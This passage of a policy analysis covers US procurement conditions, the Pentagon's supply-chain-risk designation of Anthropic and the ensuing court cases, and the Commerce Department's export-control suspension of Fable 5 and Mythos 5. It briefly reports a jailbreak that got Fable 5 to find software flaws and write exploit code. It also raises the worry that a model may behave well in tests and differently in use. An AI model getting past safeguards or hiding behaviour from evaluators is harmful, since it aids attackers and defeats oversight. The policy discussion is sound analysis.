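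Britain's rule is much lighter. Its procurement policy note 017, published in February 2025, suggests questions that government buyers can ask bidders, including whether they used AI to write the bid and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Buyers don't score the answers. The questions help a department notice that it is buying AI, but they don't require anything of the company that trained the model.

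### Whether buying power can raise safety standards

The American rules could change. A future administration could add a testing condition to GSA's clause, and supporters of procurement as an oversight tool hope that developers would accept it to keep the government's business. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Developers value government contracts more than it costs them to meet the condition.
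2. Officials use their bargaining power to ask for safety.
3. Officials can detect a breach and are willing to lose the supplier over it.
4. Developers apply the improvement to all their models, so that the public benefits too.

In summer 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts can be used to roughly gauge how much government money matters to these developers. The comparison below treats the full $200 million as one year's income, which is a generous assumption because the department may spend far less.

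| Developer | Approximate annual sales | $200 million as a share | Time taken to sell that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion (annual rate at the end of 2025) | 2.2% | 8 days |
| OpenAI | $13 billion (2025) | 1.5% | 6 days |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $403 billion (2025) | 0.05% | 4 hours |

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown since, so their percentages are probably lower now. xAI had much smaller sales and more to gain, but its owner, SpaceX, has other large sources of income.

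Whether a $200 million contract ceiling is enough to get a developer to accept a condition depends on the condition. Twenty extra safety testers at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million, or 5% of the ceiling, and a developer might well hire them to keep the contract. Delaying a new model by 30 days could cost more than the entire contract. OpenAI's sales in 2025 averaged about $1.07 billion every 30 days, so if a new model would raise sales by a fifth, the delay would cost about $214 million. On money alone, the government can get a developer to provide documents and run extra tests, but not to accept a long delay or remove a profitable ability.

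The Defense Department's ceilings leave out civilian agencies and later military agreements. Even so, the government would have to spend $1.3 billion a year with OpenAI to equal a tenth of the company's 2025 sales. GSA's recent deals don't guarantee spending on that scale. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies get 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had agreed in September to 27 months of discounted access, according to Jamison (2026) in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*.

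In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their products for $1, which suggests that developers want government customers for more than the immediate income. A developer may hope that officials will become regular users, or that banks and hospitals will trust a product the government has approved. Unlike work for ordinary customers, work on classified networks also gives a developer a chance to learn what military and intelligence users need and to become hard to replace. The income from these sales therefore understates the government's bargaining power, perhaps by a lot.

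But a developer eager for classified work may also agree to weaken its safeguards. Officials can use buying power to press for any condition, and in 2025 and 2026 they asked mostly for low prices, political neutrality, data protection and fewer limits on government use. The second premise is therefore the weakest at present. Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up government business rather than accept a condition it strongly opposes, and another developer could do the same over an expensive safety rule.

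Officials may also hesitate to lose a supplier. NSPM-11 directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", which makes it awkward to reject one over a missed safety test. The same memorandum directs them to buy from several vendors, so they should have alternatives. Detecting a breach is harder. A buyer can check whether a model card exists, but judging the quality of the tests behind it requires the skilled staff that CAISI is short of.

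### Resellers and separate government versions

Purchasing conditions can reach a developer that never signs a federal contract, because many agencies buy AI through other companies. A "flow-down" rule requires the company that signs, called the prime contractor, to put certain duties into its agreements with suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that GSA's June draft extended these duties to companies that develop, host, adapt or deliver a model, some of which might have no contract with the government.

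A small reseller has little power to enforce such a duty. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, which discusses the March draft, gives the hypothetical example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it gets the model under a standard click-through agreement that it can't negotiate. It could ask the developer for better terms, find another model or stop selling to the government. One request would probably achieve nothing, but if hundreds of resellers asked for the same changes, the developer might offer standard government terms.

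In October, GSA narrowed the rule so that flow-down duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is close to Nvidia's request that obligations "follow the data, not the model’s authorship". A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never sees the government's data therefore appears to be exempt. The limit makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but the clause is now less useful for overseeing the company that trained the model.

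Developers can also meet the government's conditions by building a separate version of their models for government use. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. A developer could also tighten safeguards for just one customer, so a safety rule that applied only to the government's version would not benefit the public.

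A developer can't confine every precaution to the version it sells to the government. If it trains its government and public versions from the same base model, protecting that model's weights from theft protects both. Giving CAISI a few weeks to test the base model before any version goes on sale would also inform officials about the public version. These precautions are the best candidates for a purchasing condition, particularly if testing can run alongside the developer's own preparations without delaying the launch. A contract clause requiring them would have to cover the company's conduct outside the sale, which GSA's clause does not do.

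## Excluding a developer from government purchasing

An agency can stop buying from a developer that won't accept its terms. It can do this in several ways, which differ in what officials have to prove and how much other business the developer loses.

The simplest way for an agency to stop buying from a developer is to let the contract expire. No supplier is entitled to a new contract, so the agency doesn't have to find fault with the developer. Ending a contract early is more drastic, but it still affects only that contract.

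Debarment shuts a company out of new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. It is meant for misconduct such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. Officials must tell the company what they accuse it of and let it respond. A debarred company also loses most subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for sales of off-the-shelf products.

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Officials don't have to prove misconduct, because the finding concerns what might happen. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

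### The two supply-chain statutes

The department relied on two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. The second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
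| What officials have to find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which officials can postpone in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

A supplier has 60 days from the notice to challenge an exclusion under section 4713, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Under section 3252, the defense secretary must tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work.

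Section 3252 covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Suppose a company writes command software for the army and also runs a website for a chain of shops. The department could keep Claude out of the command software, but it could not stop the company from using Claude on the website or another agency from buying Claude. The section 4713 exclusion applies more widely within the department's own supply chain. It blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but not in their other work.

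### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

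These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

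On weapons, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued mainly that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a term allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department.

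Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, but he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase the technology out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an instruction to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote that the company's true aim was "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

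Hegseth's post also forbade anyone who did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have made Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, choose between Anthropic and its military customers. Neither supply-chain statute allows a ban that broad, and the government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it.

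Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, the Treasury ended its use of them, and the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block them with firewalls.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the formal justification afterwards in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. In the memorandum, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and cited the company's increasingly "hostile" conduct in the press. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

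### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each statute has its own route for a challenge.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly |
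| 27 August | Northern District of California | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The same three judges upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In April, the D.C. Circuit thought the danger of judges interfering with military supplies during a war outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

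Lin's August ruling found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The department had also broken its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, because Michael had written this one. The record did not describe the less intrusive measures the department was supposed to consider.

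The evidence for the supposed danger was also weak. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. In court, the department stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. According to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law & Crime, the department said its "true concern" was that the company might secretly build limits into a future model.

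Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority. Lin also left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority gave the key verbs their dictionary meanings, so "deny" meant only to decline to allow something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case.

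Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition of a risk would cover any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

The different wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was "an adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person". But the courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals court found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. Michael's memorandum gives both reasons, so it is hard to say whether the department would have done the same if Anthropic had refused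 without criticizing it publicly.

Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The department had cited urgency to justify acting immediately, but gave itself six months to stop using the product. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

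For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but civilian agencies can buy it. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors after the September ruling to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that does both military and civilian work may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that no employee used it on a defense contract.

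### The agreements with eight other companies

In May 2026, while both cases were pending, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House account does not name the companies or give the terms of the agreements. Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services, so the agreements probably include a term allowing any lawful use.

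A contract with such a term can still include some safeguards. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the business, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to staff. Outsiders can't check his claim without the contract text.

The agreements weaken the claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto, because a department with eight other suppliers can usually take its work elsewhere when one company refuses it.

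### Who should set the limits on military use

The first argument for the government is that it is more accountable than an AI company, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the company's head.

Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but even this arrangement is impractical in a war, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the telephone.

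The department also had some reason to worry about what a developer might train into a model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. That was an accident, but a deliberate limit could be harder to find, since a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument applies to every developer, however, and the department conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of this kind.

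These are all good reasons to buy from another company, but they don't by themselves justify banning contractors from using Claude or declaring its maker a danger to national security. The department argued that ending its own purchases would still leave Claude in products it bought from other companies. That is a real gap, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already have ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

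Anthropic's side argues that Congress created the power for a different purpose. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat under the older statute as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes a similar argument about section 4713, contrasting the appeals court's use of a dictionary with Congress's account of the threats it had in mind.

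The statute's text partly supports both sides. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have repeated "an adversary", which favours the majority. But "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest hidden and hostile acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. The majority's reading is also very broad. Under it, a mapping company whose licence allows only 500 users could "deny" the department the use of its software by enforcing that limit. Few people would call the company a national security risk, but only the deciding official's good judgment would protect it from being treated as one.

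Anthropic's limit on using Claude to choose human targets deserves more deference than its limit on surveillance. A developer knows more than its customer about when its model fails, so a warning that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets deserves weight, much like an aircraft maker's limit on safe speed. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. It argues that the law on surveillance is out of date, and the usual remedy for that is for Congress to change the law.

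Congress could settle much of the dispute through legislation, because an any-lawful-use term allows only what the law allows. Until it acts, the executive writes many of the rules that apply to its own weapons. In NSPM-11, Trump told the defense secretary to issue an updated directive on autonomous weapons, and a later secretary could revise that directive without a vote in Congress. The limits in a supplier's contract were therefore among the few that the department could not change on its own.

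### Pressure to remove restrictions

In this dispute the government pressed the developer to drop restrictions it wanted to keep, whereas supporters of procurement as a safety tool hope the government will press developers to accept restrictions. The pressure partly worked even before anyone mentioned a designation, since Anthropic dropped most of its military restrictions during the negotiations.

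Designation was also a much stronger threat than the loss of a contract. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its agreement with the department and more than a fifth of the company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

That estimate comes from a company seeking a court order, and it assumes the ban on commercial dealings would take effect. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, although most of the ban was on hold by then. Some direct evidence of harm comes from the first weeks, when more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

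A future administration could use the same threat of exclusion to demand stronger safeguards. A developer that stood to lose billions might accept a month's delay for testing, which it would probably refuse if only a $200 million contract were at stake. But developers that saw what happened to Anthropic may decide not to set limits on government use. The government would then get fewer warnings from developers about their own products.

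### The agencies that wanted Mythos

Five weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and parts of the government wanted it. The company later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports from around that time, cited in Lin's ruling, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were already deploying it.

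NASA was free to do so because Lin had blocked Trump's order in March. The NSA's use is harder to explain, since the agency belongs to the Defense Department and the D.C. Circuit had just refused to suspend the department's exclusion. The 180-day removal period could explain why an office kept using an old Claude model, but it doesn't easily explain why one would start using a new model.

Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. The same reasoning applies to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The department could partly answer both points by arguing that the more a military depends on a product, the more it has to fear from a supplier who might withhold it, and that a model that looks for software flaws can do less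 damage if it fails than one that helps direct an attack. These arguments support keeping Claude out of particular systems, but they don't support Trump's order to every agency, and they are hard to reconcile with letting a suspected saboteur's model access the code of sensitive government systems.

Federal agencies treated Anthropic inconsistently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked" the company out "forever". Yet GSA expanded its discount deal with Anthropic in October. Anthropic could hold out partly because its models were hard to replace. A developer whose models were only as good as its rivals' would have had much less bargaining power.

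## Export controls as a way to halt a released model

Anthropic lost government business when the Defense Department excluded it, but it could still sell its models to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make the company withdraw two models from all its customers, three days after their launch.

### What counts as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations on machines, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company that emails a controlled design to a factory abroad has exported it.

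An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a chip maker in Texas shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian engineer working there on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to India. Without this rule, a foreign government could send people to American companies to learn what it wasn't allowed to buy. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

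BIS publishes a list of items that need a licence. It can also require a licence because of who will use an item and for what purpose, and it can impose this requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter:

1. BIS decides that an export carries an unacceptable risk, for example that the item will end up with a foreign weapons programme.
2. It tells the exporter privately that a named export now needs a licence.
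3. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.
4. The company stops the export or applies for a licence, which BIS can refuse.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued broader public rules. Commerce can send the letters quickly partly because few people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter (S&P Global, 2026).

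### From launch to withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
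| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

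The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have asked for a withdrawal that Anthropic thought their evidence didn't justify.

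Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A wilful violation of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

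Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies also use the models through internal tools and autonomous agents. So even a check at login would have missed many foreign users. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, although the order was about foreigners.

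The reported bypass does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. The Amazon researchers had bypassed safeguards on the public model, but Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who were supposed to have access to its full abilities. Withdrawing it took a tool away from defenders in the United States and allied countries.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return first. His second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic supply the model to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company may have needed some of them to repair the safeguards. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week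 government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. A persistent user could still get through occasionally, but Anthropic says the answers they get are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch the user.

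Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the industry.

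The company did not publicly agree to wait for government approval before a launch. In his second letter, Lutnick mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate, so the private understanding may include more than the published one.

### A request to OpenAI and a rule on chips

No is-informed letter about another developer's model has become public, but the letters are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that Commerce has sent none. The administration restricted the next major American launch through a request instead. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had made such a request before a model's release.

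OpenAI agreed and launched the model the next day to about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position (Fortune, 2026), but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed.

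BIS has not turned the June letter into a general rule on AI models. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns foreign companies that rent American chips in overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS therefore controls the chips' shipment and does not have to argue that using a chip over the internet is itself an export.

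In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the public control list, and it was the only published export rule that covered them. The rescission came five months after the department halted two models under export law.

### Whether access is an export

Lutnick's action was lawful only if giving someone access to the models was an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

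| What Commerce controls | Who loses access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Well, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who would receive them | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Poorly, judging by past practice |

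Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and covered all use by foreigners, so Commerce has to defend the broadest of these positions. Users of Fable 5 receive answers to their prompts, but never its weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

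Congress also seems to have thought BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access, though legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

Commerce could reply that a model reveals more about itself in use than ordinary software does. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code. The risk of distillation would also justify controls on bulk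 use better than it would justify barring a Canadian programmer from asking a question.

Even if access is an export, Commerce needed grounds to require a licence. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give Commerce a factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented. Officials might justify a worldwide control on the practical ground that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a British name, but the regulation would still have to permit one.

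Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the act sets for identifying such technologies. Kessler's statement that is-informed letters need no interagency review does not fully answer their question, which was about the separate process for emerging technologies.

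Lawyers have reached different conclusions about the letter. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the text. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which examines the text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Just Security describes the use of a private letter as familiar but its breadth as unprecedented. The government has a strong case for controlling the weights but, unless Congress changes the law, a weak one for controlling every foreigner's access to a hosted model.

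### What a company can ask a court to do

Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence or negotiate. In court, it would mainly have to argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

The first known lawsuit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. In its complaint, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that the government had exceeded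 its powers under the export control act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

Fable 5 returned eight days after Legion sued, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to intervene. Timing generally weakens judicial review of such suspensions. A letter takes effect in an evening and a lawsuit takes weeks at best, so Commerce can end a suspension before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

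A developer might also claim that officials had acted out of hostility. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Judge Lin found the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation", so a national security justification doesn't always end a court's inquiry. But retaliation would be harder to prove in the June case, because officials had an outside report of a security flaw and the letter gave no reasons that a judge could compare with their public statements.

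### Speech protections

Legion also made a speech argument, claiming that Fable 5 counts as "informational materials", which the emergency powers act bars the president from restricting. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this arguable. But the claim may not help much, because Lutnick cited the 2018 export control act, which does not have the same exemption.

The First Amendment is a broader protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to a model, because nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks, and it isn't settled whether text that a model produces is anyone's speech. However, Americans have a right to receive information, and the June order cut them off from a product that mainly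 produces text.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, urged lawyers to develop challenges based on free speech and asked who besides the developers would have standing to sue. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. American courts are most suspicious of licensing speech when an official can refuse permission without a standard, a deadline or prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's letter included none of these, so it would be very hard to defend if a court decided that it restricted speech.

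### One jailbreak as a reason for recall

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier developer. This argument depends on every frontier model having such jailbreaks, which is well supported, since UK AISI has reported bypassing the safeguards of every system it tested. It also depends on the government having applied this standard, which nobody outside the government can confirm because Lutnick gave no reasons.

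Sacks's account suggests a narrower standard, under which the government intervenes when a developer refuses to act on a credible report. Developers could meet that standard and keep releasing models. But OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 though no bypass had been publicly reported, so by late June officials seem to have been worried about powerful cyber models in general. Other launches went ahead that summer, so the government either did not hold the standard Anthropic feared or applied it inconsistently.

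There is a good case for acting before the facts are clear. When a report comes in, officials can't yet tell whether a bypass unlocks one minor ability or many dangerous ones. A developer can turn a hosted model back on within hours, while the victims of an attack may never fully recover. Let *p* be the probability that the bypass is seriously dangerous, *H* the daily harm if it is, and *C* the daily cost of a suspension. Suspending the model is worthwhile as long as

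p × H > C

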